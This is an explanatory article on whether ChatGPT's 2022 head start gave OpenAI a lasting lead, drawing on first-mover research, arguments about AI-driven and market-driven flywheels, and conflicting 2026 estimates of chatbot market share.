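# First-mover advantage and capability leads in generative AI

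## ChatGPT's head start and the kinds of lead it could bring

ChatGPT is a chat assistant, a program that answers questions and carries out requests in conversation. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released it on 30 November 2022. It is a form of generative AI, which produces new text, images or computer code from patterns learned in existing material. Other companies had already built similar chatbots, but ChatGPT was the first to reach a mass audience, and it had almost no competition for that audience for a few months.

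A head start like this may give a firm what business scholars call a first-mover advantage, a benefit it keeps because it entered the market first, beyond what its product would have earned if all firms had entered together. A company with the best product would win customers whenever it entered, so gains that come from product quality don't count. In 2023 many people expected OpenAI's advantage to be large and to grow. By late 2026 OpenAI still has the most users, but Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, has passed it in revenue, and several companies have matched or passed its models. It is therefore unclear whether the head start gave OpenAI a strategic advantage or only market share.

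### The launch and the rivals' answers

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT at launch as a free research preview, meant to gather users' feedback and expose the system's weaknesses. The company had not planned a mass product. According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, employees bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Bove (2023) reported in Fortune that it had a million within five days.

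The best-known figure from those months, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, comes from Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). It is an imprecise estimate that analysts at the bank UBS made from Similarweb's web-traffic data. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, cited a UBS research note for a figure of 123 million, and called them both "visitors" and "active users". Gizmodo reported that UBS's estimate for December 2022 was about 57 million. Brady (2023), in *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's own count of 100 million *weekly* users on 6 November 2023. A weekly count is stricter because it leaves out people who visit only once a month. Growth was very fast by any of these figures. UBS estimated that TikTok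 had taken nine months to reach 100 million monthly users and Instagram two and a half years.

Competitors moved quickly. Google declared an internal "code red" and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, according to *ChatGPT changed the world*, Quartz's look back at ChatGPT's first three years. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat mode to its Bing search engine, running on an OpenAI model. Anthropic opened its assistant, Claude, to a wider public on 14 March, after some months of closed testing with companies such as Notion and DuckDuckGo (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude*, 2023). A week later Google began admitting people in the United States and Britain to Bard, which *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) introduced as an early experiment. The same day, *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot* (Liedtke, 2023) described Google as scrambling to catch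 up with Microsoft.

Other companies took longer. Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger in September 2023, and Elon Musk's xAI announced Grok that November. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its first chat models the same month, though few people outside the field noticed it until its phone app topped download charts in January 2025.

OpenAI had no large competitor in the market for about ten weeks and was less than four months ahead of Google. It gained an audience in that time.

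### Commercial, capability and decisive leads

People who call a company "ahead" in AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A **commercial lead** means having more users, usage or revenue than rivals. It can come from a better product, but also from price, a famous name or an app that is already on people's phones. A **capability lead** means having models that can do more than rivals' best models. It can be measured in test scores or in the months rivals need to catch up. A **decisive lead** is a capability lead so large that rivals can no longer catch up with the leader or constrain it. People who worry about the concentration of power care most about this kind of lead, because the leader would no longer have to fear losing customers to an equally good product.

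A firm can succeed commercially without leading technically, as the Japanese electronics manufacturer Matsushita did. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993), a study of which firms win new markets, describes how Matsushita, nicknamed *maneshita denki* ("electronics that have been copied"), generally let Sony innovate and then competed on manufacturing and marketing. The study lists RCA and Matsushita as the market leaders in video recorders, which they entered in 1977, 21 years after the American firm Ampex built the first working machine.

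A company can also lead in model rankings without having the largest audience. Seitz (2025) noted in *The AI Arms Race* that a new version of Grok topped a user-ranked leaderboard in February 2025. xAI's audience was far smaller than ChatGPT's at the time.

A commercial lead becomes a capability lead only if having customers helps a company build better models. That lead becomes decisive only if the company improves its models in this way faster than rivals can copy the results. Understanding where this could happen requires a rough idea of how companies make an assistant.

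### How a company builds an assistant

The work has three stages. In the first, *pre-training*, engineers give a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, an enormous quantity of text. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. After billions of passages, the result is a *large language model* that has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but it only continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Pre-training requires large sums of money for specialised chips, electricity and people who know how to keep such a run from failing.

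*Post-training* turns this raw model into something that behaves like an assistant. OpenAI's launch post describes how the company did it for ChatGPT:

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these with older examples of instructions and answers, and trained the model to imitate them.
2. Trainers ranked several alternative answers to the same message from best to worst. From these rankings OpenAI trained a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score and learns to score the preferred answer above the others.
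3. The assistant then produced answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization adjusted the assistant in small steps towards higher scores. OpenAI went round this loop several times.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's trainers provided the human judgements, but the method doesn't require them to come from trainers. A user who clicks "thumbs down" or rephrases a question three times also provides a judgement about an answer. This is the main way a large audience might improve a model.

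The last stage is the *product*, which includes the website and apps, the filters for harmful requests, the memory of earlier conversations and the price. Google also distinguished the product from the model when it described Bard as an interface to a large language model. Companies learn most directly from users' behaviour at this stage, because they can see which features people return to. Users also form habits around the product.

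Staff matter at every stage because much of the skill lies in choices nobody has written down, such as which text to leave out of the training data or when to stop training.

The launch post also shows that little of ChatGPT was new in November 2022. Its underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training on Microsoft's Azure computers early that year, so no ChatGPT user had contributed to it. The new parts were the post-training for dialogue and a free web page where anyone could use the model. OpenAI hoped to collect feedback after the launch and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful reports, with a particular interest in harmful answers.

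### Where an early entrant can gain

The standard list of reasons why moving first might help a company comes from *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988), a review of existing research by two Stanford management scholars. It identifies three sources of advantage: technological leadership, control of scarce assets, and buyers' switching costs.

Technological leadership, in their account, comes from the learning curve (a firm improves or lowers its costs with experience) or from winning a race for a patent or a discovery. A company with a chat assistant would learn from serving millions of people which answers fail, what people ask for, and how to run the model at lower cost. If those lessons go back into training, they create a user-data loop, in which more users yield more data, a better model and then more users. Patents have mattered less than secrecy. Google would not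 share many details of how Bard worked because the models had become valuable intellectual property, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*. Secrecy is a weaker protection than a patent, since an employee who leaves can take the secrets along.

A pioneer can also acquire scarce assets before anyone else wants them. In this market they include advanced chips, data-centre capacity, experienced researchers, licences to use published text, and the position of default assistant on a phone or in a browser. Fame and early revenue would help a company secure these assets first. But OpenAI was unusual for a pioneer because older, richer firms already owned many of them. Google had its own data centres and the Android operating system, while OpenAI was renting its computing power from Microsoft.

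Switching costs are what a customer loses by moving to a rival, in money, time, stored data or habit. Someone who leaves an AI assistant could lose past conversations, saved preferences or a feel for how to phrase requests. A business may have to rewrite software built around one company's model. In the early months these costs were close to zero, since a question typed into ChatGPT could also be typed into Claude. Even when switching is easy, buyers may stay with the first product they used. Golder and Tellis review two older theories of why. In one, people favour the first brand that worked for them because they are certain that it works. In the other, a pioneer can become the standard by which people judge later products.

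### The case for following

Montgomery and Lieberman gave equal attention to the disadvantages of moving first. Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, and they enter after much of the uncertainty is gone. Shifts in technology give them new ways to enter the market, and the incumbent may be too inflexible to respond.

Competitors could easily free-ride on OpenAI's work from the start. OpenAI named ChatGPT's training method in its launch post, and DeepMind, Google's research laboratory, was already using human feedback too. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* compared ChatGPT with Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind had introduced shortly before. Google then built Bard on LaMDA, its own conversational model, and tuned it with the same technique. OpenAI had itself been a free-rider, since its models use the transformer, a network design that Google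 researchers published in 2017. ChatGPT's launch also reduced competitors' uncertainty about demand. Nobody at OpenAI had guessed how many people wanted a chatbot, but by February 2023 every competitor knew, without having spent anything to find out.

Most studies before 1993 found that pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets on average and that nearly half were market leaders. Golder and Tellis distrusted the data because the main databases covered only surviving firms and relied on one person at each firm to say whether it had been a pioneer. In one database, 52 percent of firms claimed to have been pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used articles and books, written where possible while each market was forming, to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Fourteen of the categories were too old for anyone to identify the first seller, so the estimates of how often pioneers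 lose come from the other 36.

They defined a *market pioneer* as the first firm to sell in a category, and counted a pioneer as a failure if sales under its original brand name had ended. They also followed *early leaders*, the firms with the largest market share during a category's first period of fast growth.

| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
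| Still led the category | 11% | 53% |
| Still led, categories begun after the Second World War | 6% | 44% |

Many pioneers in the sample are now little known. Chux sold disposable nappies eleven years before Pampers, and MITS sold personal computers six years before IBM. In the post-war categories, the typical pioneer led for five years. The choice of categories does not seem to explain the result, since 19 of the 36 came from a list of long-lived leading brands or from markets with famous pioneers, which should have favoured pioneers.

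A critic in the Los Angeles Times (1996) fairly objected that the failure rate was too high, because many start-ups disappear when they are sold at a profit. Golder and Tellis also conceded that they had measured market share, not profit, and that they had not separated the effect of timing from that of price, advertising or good management.

It is harder to decide which column ChatGPT belongs in. It was not the first working chatbot of its kind, and "first to sell" is a poor description of a free preview. It looks much more like an early leader, and on that reading the record is encouraging for OpenAI. But a firm that leads during the growth phase has already shown that it can make and sell the product, so its later success may have little to do with when it entered the market. Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' willingness to commit large resources, and note that these firms entered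 an average of 13 years after the pioneers. ARF, the Advertising Research Foundation, summarises a later study by Golder and two colleagues, which found that half of leading brands lost their position within 12 to 52 years, depending on the type of category, and almost never regained it; ChatGPT is not yet four years old. All these figures concern market share, so even the favourable column is evidence only about commercial leads.

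Later research on when moving first helps has repeatedly pointed to the pace of technical change. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2005 finding by Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla that pioneers do best where both the market and the technology develop slowly. A 2016 study of European mobile operators supports this, finding that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. By this reasoning, generative AI is among the least promising markets for a pioneer, because it has had several such generational changes since 2022. Network effects can favor pioneers. Even fast followers struggle where a service becomes more useful to each person as others join, as on social media, but it is not obvious that a chat assistant works like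 that.

After almost four decades, Marvin Lieberman thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He advises industry giants to usually wait and follow fast, since they have the resources to exploit what the pioneer has learned, but he thinks a small start-up has no good option except to go first. In November 2022 Google was an industry giant, while OpenAI, despite Microsoft's backing, was much closer to a small start-up.

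## Why an early lead was expected to grow

Most pioneers in other industries lost their markets, so a head start alone was not enough reason to expect OpenAI's lead to grow. People who expected it to grow gave two different reasons. Some thought the company with the best model would use it to build the next one and pull away, with or without customers. Others thought users would bring in data and money, which the leader could use to build better models and hire staff. Both arguments describe a *flywheel*, a loop in which being ahead produces something that puts the leader further ahead. They depend on different evidence, so if ChatGPT lost half its users, that would seriously weaken the second argument but hardly affect the first.

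### AI that builds better AI

The first argument goes back to at least 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, defended it in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that human researchers' brains stay the same as they improve AI, but improving a program that could do AI research would also improve the researcher. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction keeps growing if each splitting atom causes slightly more than one further split on average, and dies away if it causes slightly less. He thought the first project to cross the equivalent line in AI might leave everyone else behind, even if it started small.

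In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked when a project would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. This requires more than a decisive lead over rival companies, since the holder could overrule governments too. In his account, the answer depends largely on how much time separates the front-runner from the next project and on the length of the *takeoff*, the time AI needs to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

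A six-month lead matters more if takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, is fast. The leading project would finish a takeoff that lasts days before the second project begins, whereas several projects would go through a decades-long takeoff at the same time and watch each other closely. The leader's advantage in capability can therefore grow even if its lead in months doesn't, because faster progress means a much larger gain each month.

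Customers play almost no part in this argument. A secret project with no users could beat a company with a billion. ChatGPT's popularity would matter only if it brought in the money for the chips and researchers that got OpenAI to the threshold first.

Hanson doubted that any single team could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He thought progress in computing came from many small innovations made at many firms, and that these spread as employees change jobs and firms copy one another's products and sell each other tools and components. A team that kept everything to itself would have to progress faster than all the others combined. Yudkowsky replied that an improvement to one AI might be useless in another with a different design, so there would be less to share than Hanson supposed. They disagreed about whether the important gains would be few and private or many and easy to copy.

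In 2008 neither man had much evidence. There is more now. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code that the company added to its software in May 2026. But if rivals have comparable coding tools, they get the same speed-up, and nobody's lead grows as a result.

### A lead that grows through the market

The best-known early statement of the market argument is *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. The New York Times published it in June 2017. Lee wrote that machines with general intelligence might be hundreds of years away, if they ever came, but he expected the leaders in AI to keep pulling ahead because it was an industry where "strength begets strength". He argued that more data make a better product, which brings in more data, and that the data also attract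 talented people, who improve the product further.

Lee applied this mainly to countries. He thought most of the profits would go to the United States and China, and other countries might become their economic dependents. A commentary on his 2018 book used the same loop to predict a "winner-takes-all tendency" among companies, as quoted in the blog post *Some key themes from Kai-Fu Lee's new book* (pbokelly, 2018).

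Lee had narrow systems in mind, such as a program that decides whether to give someone a loan by studying earlier borrowers. Only lenders have repayment histories, so a newcomer can't get them without first finding customers. A language model, by contrast, learns most of what it knows from text that several companies can collect. Lee's loop therefore applies to ChatGPT mainly in post-training, where people's reactions to answers are useful.

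In *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act*, Yasar, Chong and colleagues (2023) argued that the European Union should bring generative AI under its law on dominant online platforms before a few companies became impossible to dislodge. They expected the most popular assistants to collect the most feedback. They also expected switching to become harder as companies built AI into search, note-taking and office programs, because users would have to move their data and projects.

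Their evidence was mostly an analogy with other digital markets, where such advantages had entrenched the companies that held them. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't favour OpenAI in particular. Of the four companies they named as driving the industry, three (Google, Microsoft and Meta) were already giants. Much of the argument is about the benefits of size, which a pioneer gets only if it grows big before the existing giants respond.

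### Anthropic's forecast and Altman's "hopeless"

Anthropic, then behind OpenAI, told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The prediction appeared in documents that the news site TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI. It planned a model called Claude-next, ten times more powerful than any that existed, and expected to spend a billion dollars on it within 18 months. Training would take about 10^25 arithmetic operations on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic said such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy.

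The passage that AIwire reproduced doesn't explain why an early lead would grow. The most natural explanation is financial. If each generation of models costs several times as much as the last, only companies that earn a lot from the current generation can pay for the next. But the documents also described Claude-next as a step towards "AI self-teaching", which is closer to Yudkowsky's argument. They may well have combined the two ideas, since a model that automates much of the economy would presumably also automate some AI research.

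The forecast was also a sales pitch, and investors who believed it had a strong reason to invest quickly. *Anthropic Observations*, a commentary on Vox's July 2023 profile of the company, interpreted the forecast as a claim that whoever got ahead would have an unstoppable lead, and found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation that it built frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) for safety research. Anthropic expected a lead to become unstoppable only two or three years after the forecast, so in its view ChatGPT's launch had not settled who would win, and a company that was behind in 2023 could still take a permanent lead.

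The models of 2025 and 2026 now exist, and no single company has pulled far ahead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a commentary from 2026, calls the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic "too close to call", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI in May as playing catch-up despite its early lead. Anthropic's forecast looks better if "anyone" meant new companies without billions of dollars, because Second Thoughts counts only OpenAI and Anthropic as setting the course of AI. The forecast also covered "subsequent cycles", which have barely begun.

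Sam Altman's famous remark on the subject was narrower than people remember. In June 2023, at an event in Delhi, the investor Rajan Anandan asked him how an Indian start-up might build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many uses. Analytics Drift's *Sam Altman Says His Remarks About Possibility of Indian Model Like ChatGPT* quotes part of the question, in which Anandan imagined three very clever engineers with $10 million each. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", and that it was their job to try anyway. In the fuller wording that CoinGape printed, he said he believed both. Goyal (2023), in *Totally hopeless but it's your job to try*, repeated the remark in a news digest on 9 June but left out the engineers and their budget. The head of the Indian technology firm Tech Mahindra replied on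 Twitter with "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED", and Altman protested that people had taken him out of context.

Altman was right that three engineers could not have paid for a frontier training run. But high costs keep small companies out without increasing the leader's advantage over other rich companies, so his point was no reason to expect OpenAI to stay ahead of Google. When he returned to India in February 2025, Altman said his comment had been about cost at a specific time, and that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, Storyboard18 reported.

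### What economists expected in 2023

Vipra and Korinek (2023) analysed these effects separately in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can supply the market more cheaply than several can.

An early lead was expected to grow mainly because training a model is expensive, but answering one more question with it is cheap. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at more than $100 million. Spread over a million users, $100 million is $100 per user, and over 100 million users it is one dollar. An entrant with a similar model and few customers would have to charge much more or accept losses. A single model can also serve many industries with small adjustments, which spreads the training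 cost further.

Vipra and Korinek considered network effects "relatively minor" by comparison. They saw some benefit from the data users generate and from the tutorials and add-on services that other people create for the most popular model. These benefits are indirect, unlike those of a telephone network, which becomes more useful to each person as others join.

Their findings on scarce resources were mixed. Large technology companies held most of the private text that might set one model apart, which helps Google more than it helps a pioneer. Computing power was expensive, but not enough to keep entrants out for long at the level of performance models had reached by 2023. They expected its cost to become the real barrier with larger models. Experienced researchers were so rare that an entrant would have to hire some from the leaders, and would probably have to pay them more to join a company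 that was behind.

Vipra and Korinek then considered timing, using the 2005 finding by the management scholars Suarez and Lanzolla about the pace of technology and markets. They judged that the market would grow quickly, because the same model could be useful almost everywhere. They judged that the technology was moving relatively slowly, because its large improvements over ten years had come in occasional jumps, and they thought some of the recent excitement might be due to better products rather than better models. When technology moves slowly and the market grows quickly, a pioneer doesn't keep its advantage automatically. It has to spend heavily on products, marketing and distribution, and it has good reason to make sure that it produces the next jump itself.

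The judgement about pace was reasonable in September 2023, but much of the argument depends on it, and later events have cast doubt on it. Vipra and Korinek recognised the risk. They wrote that if models began to improve themselves even a little, technical change would become rapid and sustained, and only incumbents that invested even more, in research as well as in everything else, would gain a lasting advantage.

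Bostrom and the management scholars thus draw nearly opposite conclusions from fast progress. Bostrom argues that it allows the leader to pull out of reach, while Suarez and Lanzolla argue that it gives followers repeated chances to overtake a pioneer. They differ because Bostrom's leader makes the progress in-house, with an AI that nobody else has, whereas in an ordinary industry the next breakthrough may come from any firm, and often comes from one other than the leader. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly therefore can't show which view is right unless it also shows where the advances come from and how soon others have them.

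### "We have no moat"

Some people in the industry thought the advances would spread almost at once. Fortune (2023) reported that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a memo among his colleagues in early April 2023. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", the investor Warren Buffett's word for whatever protects a business from its competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on the website of the research firm SemiAnalysis on 4 May, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

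Sernau's case rested on two months of events. On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. It gave the models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces, only to selected researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. By mid-March hobbyists could fine-tune a LLaMA model (train it further for a particular purpose) on a single consumer graphics card in a few hours. On 19 March a group from several universities introduced Vicuna, a LLaMA-based chatbot that had cost $300 to train. The group had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, a form of *distillation*, in which one model acquires some of another's abilities by training on its outputs.

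A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made much of this possible. A language model stores its weights in large tables, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA leaves the tables unchanged and learns a correction to each one, which it stores as the product of two much thinner tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 have 65,536 between them, or 256 times fewer. Sernau put the cost of such an update at about $100 and noted that people could stack one on top of another. Hundreds of volunteers could then build on each other's work, while a company that trained a new giant model from scratch discarded its earlier refinements.

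Like Hanson, he thought departing staff would take secrets with them. He wrote that Google's researchers were joining other companies so regularly that Google should assume its competitors knew everything it knew.

Some of Sernau's evidence was weak. The claim that Vicuna matched Google's Bard came from a test graded by GPT-4, a method Sernau himself called suspect. In another test, people compared answers from ChatGPT with answers from Koala, a free chatbot built at Berkeley, and more than half the time they preferred Koala or had no preference. That is impressive for a model that cost $100, but people judging short chats may respond to a pleasant manner as much as to ability. Most of the free models he praised also depended on LLaMA, which Meta had paid for. Patel and Ahmad added a note saying that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with him.

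Vipra and Korinek wrote partly in reply to Sernau. They accepted that competition was intense behind the frontier, where open models were improving fast, but saw substantial barriers at the frontier. Both positions can be right. Sernau also claimed that people won't pay for a restricted model if a free one is about as good. If so, a company could have the best model and earn little from it. The leading companies in 2026 still keep their best models closed and charge for them, so he seems to have overestimated how soon free models would be good enough for everyone.

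He was more accurate about the speed of imitation. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), other groups have usually matched a leading company's model within a few months or years, and more companies are likely to catch up if the leaders' progress slows. The frontier would then stay in one place for longer, and researchers at the leading firms might leave to start their own companies.

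### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

A small model, meant purely as an illustration, combines the two sides of this dispute. Let *g* be the leader's advantage, measured in months. In each period the flywheel adds a share *r* of the existing lead, and imitation removes a share *s* of it:

g(t+1) = (1 + r − s) · g(t)

The lead grows only if *r*, the rate at which the flywheel adds to it, is larger than *s*, the rate at which imitation reduces it. If the two are equal, the lead stays the same. To use invented numbers, suppose that a company starts six months ahead, that its flywheel adds 30 percent per period, and that imitation removes either 10 or 50 percent.

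| Periods passed | Lead if r = 0.3 and s = 0.1 | Lead if r = 0.3 and s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 1 | 7.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 8.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 3 | 10.4 months | 3.1 months |
| 4 | 12.4 months | 2.5 months |

The flywheel is equally strong in both columns, but after four periods the lead has doubled in one and fallen by more than half in the other. Showing that a flywheel exists is therefore not enough to establish that a lead will grow, though much of the writing from 2017 to 2023 did only that. Lee described what adds to a lead and said little about what erodes it, while Sernau did roughly the reverse.

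The model treats *r* and *s* as fixed, although a company may guard its secrets better over time or lose half its best researchers in a month. With the values in the table, the lead never falls below zero, so the model can't represent a follower overtaking the leader, as Anthropic has done in revenue. It also measures the lead in months, but Bostrom's argument implies that a lead of fewer months can still be worth more if progress speeds up enough.

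In practice, *r* is the sum of several feedback loops. Each implies a testable prediction, and one can fail even if the others hold. AI's help with AI research belongs mostly to the money loop, because a company has to buy the chips its automated researchers run on.

| Loop | How it would enlarge the lead | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Users' messages and reactions become training material that rivals lack. | Companies with far fewer users build equally good models. |
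| Switching costs and network effects | Stored history, habit or other people's use of the product keeps customers from leaving. | Many people use two or more assistants at once, or move soon after a better one appears. |
| Distribution | A popular assistant becomes the default on phones and in other software, which brings it more users. | The owners of those phones and programs promote their own assistants and win users with them. |
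| Talent | The best researchers want to join the leader, and their know-how stays there. | Senior staff leave, and the companies they join or found catch up. |
| Money | Revenue and investment pay for chips and staff that rivals can't afford. | Rivals with less revenue raise enough to match the leader's models, or higher spending stops producing a measurable lead. |

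## Who has the users, and how the answer depends on the measure

Most of these loops start with ChatGPT's audience, so it matters how large OpenAI's lead in users is. In October 2026 ChatGPT had 56.6 percent of visits to the websites of seven leading assistants, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), a Russian news report, cites an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that ChatGPT had 81.4 percent of the website visits and phone-app sessions of six assistants in the three months to September. Google's Gemini, the successor to Bard, is second on the first measure and third, behind Claude, on the second. Both estimates start from data sold by Similarweb.

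ChatGPT is first on every common measure, but its share ranges from 31 to 95 percent depending on what the analysts counted. Blogs often repeat one of these numbers as "market share" without explaining what it measures.

### How outsiders count users

OpenAI can count ChatGPT's users from its own records, but it publishes only an occasional total. Everyone else relies on estimates, mostly from companies that sell them.

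Similarweb estimates visits to websites using a statistical model that combines the browsing records of an anonymous panel of millions of internet users with traffic figures that some websites share directly. A visit ends after 30 minutes of inactivity or at midnight, so ten questions asked in a row count as one visit.

In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the OECD's AI team compared Similarweb's data with other sources. The data implied that 27 percent of people in a large group of countries used a chatbot website in an average month of late 2025. Microsoft's researchers estimated 30 percent, and a survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found just under 33 percent of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU. Those two sources used longer periods and broader definitions, so Similarweb's lower figure is plausible. But the comparison only tests the estimate of how many people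 use chatbots, and a panel could get that right and still give the wrong split between ChatGPT and Gemini.

Counts of web visits leave out use through phone apps, assistants built into other products, and software that calls a model through an API. Infobae notes that this especially undercounts Microsoft's Copilot, which people use inside Windows and Office, and also Claude, which many people use through programming tools.

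Graphite tries to fill the largest of these gaps by adding Similarweb's estimates of phone-app sessions, a method it explained in March 2026 in *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*. An app session is a period in which someone has the app open and is using it, with no fixed 30-minute rule. Someone who checks an answer on a phone four times in 20 minutes may therefore produce four sessions, but would produce one visit in a browser. This favours assistants that people use mainly on phones.

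Graphite compared Similarweb's web estimates with eight websites' own records and found a median correlation of 0.83 worldwide. The two usually rose and fell together, but that could happen even if Similarweb's totals were far too high or too low. The test also covered visits from search engines, not visits to chatbots. Graphite had no way to check the app data, which account for most of its sessions. It sells advice on how to appear in search results and AI answers, and its chief executive, Ethan Smith, acknowledged that he gains financially if people think both are large and growing.

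Sensor Tower, which sells data on apps and advertising, counts the number of different people who use a service in a month. This "true audience" excludes duplicates among app users, mobile web visitors and desktop visitors, according to Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026*, so someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop counts once. Sensor Tower says it tracks five million consumers globally, according to Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*.

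Apptopia, another seller of app data, estimates how many people open each app on a given day. Its chatbot figures became widely known through the newsletter Big Technology, and other outlets repeated them.

The companies' own counts don't depend on a panel, but each company chooses how to define a user and when to publish. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users on 29 September 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app in July and one billion in August. The August figure excludes AI Mode, the chat feature in Google's search engine, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites*. Momentic found no current count for Claude.

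These two totals look closer than they are, because a weekly count leaves out less frequent users whom a monthly count includes. ChatGPT's monthly audience must be at least 1.2 billion and is probably well above that. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) compared Gemini's 750 million monthly users with an estimated 810 million monthly users for ChatGPT in late 2025. But Altman had already announced more than 800 million weekly users that October, so the real gap was almost certainly wider.

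### ChatGPT's share on five measures

The table's figures for web visits are from October 2026, the latest full month available. The other rows use estimates from earlier months. Sensor Tower's estimate is from May, before ChatGPT's web traffic began to recover.

| What the analysts counted | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Similarweb |
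| Website visits and phone-app sessions | July to September 2026 | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | Similarweb, compiled by Graphite |
| Monthly users, app and web | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Sensor Tower |
| Daily app users | September 2026 | 30.7% | – | 14.9% | Apptopia |
| Clicks from assistants to other websites | September 2026 | 80.5% | 10.9% | 0.95% | Statcounter |

The monthly-user shares come from Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*, and the daily-user shares come from Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*.

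The last row shows each assistant's share of clicks from chatbot answers to other websites, though people often quote it as if it measured use of the assistants. When someone clicks a link in an answer, the browser usually sends the destination website the source of the click. Statcounter counts these clicks on websites that carry its tracking code, as Clubic's *Chatbots IA, le baromètre de septembre* explains. Grok is missing because it doesn't pass on the source. Claude's share is tiny, perhaps because people use it more for writing and programming than for finding websites.

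Even measures of these clicks disagree widely. BrightEdge, which sells brands tools for tracking their visibility in AI answers, gave ChatGPT 95.1 percent in August. Search Engine Journal reported that Graphite gave it 60 percent in July. Statcounter's figure fell from 80.48 percent in September to 51.58 percent in October, while ChatGPT's share of web visits moved by less than a percentage point. Such a large change in one month is more likely to come from the measurement than from a change in people's behavior, so the table gives Statcounter's September figures.

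### Why the shares are so far apart

The biggest difference is between browsers and phones. ChatGPT had about 5.9 billion web visits in September 2026, but EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives it 61.35 billion web and app sessions. Roughly nine-tenths of its measured activity was therefore in the app. The app's share of users is smaller, because app users open ChatGPT far more often. In the United States in May, Similarweb counted 106.1 million ChatGPT users on the web and 63.7 million in the app, with some people in both groups.

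Gemini's result is hard to believe, though. Five percent of the 76 billion sessions that Graphite counted across all six assistants in September is about 3.8 billion. Gemini's website had 2.6 billion visits that month, leaving about 1.2 billion sessions for its phone app, or little more than one a month for each of the billion users Alphabet claims. The same calculation gives Claude's app about four billion sessions. Yet Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity*, which uses data up to May, reports that Gemini's app has many times more monthly users than Claude's and that only a slightly smaller share of them return on a given day.

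Claude's growth since May could explain part of this. Many of Gemini's billion users may also rarely use it. But the session count probably misses much of Gemini's use on Android phones, where people also reach it through the Google app. If so, 81 percent overstates ChatGPT's lead.

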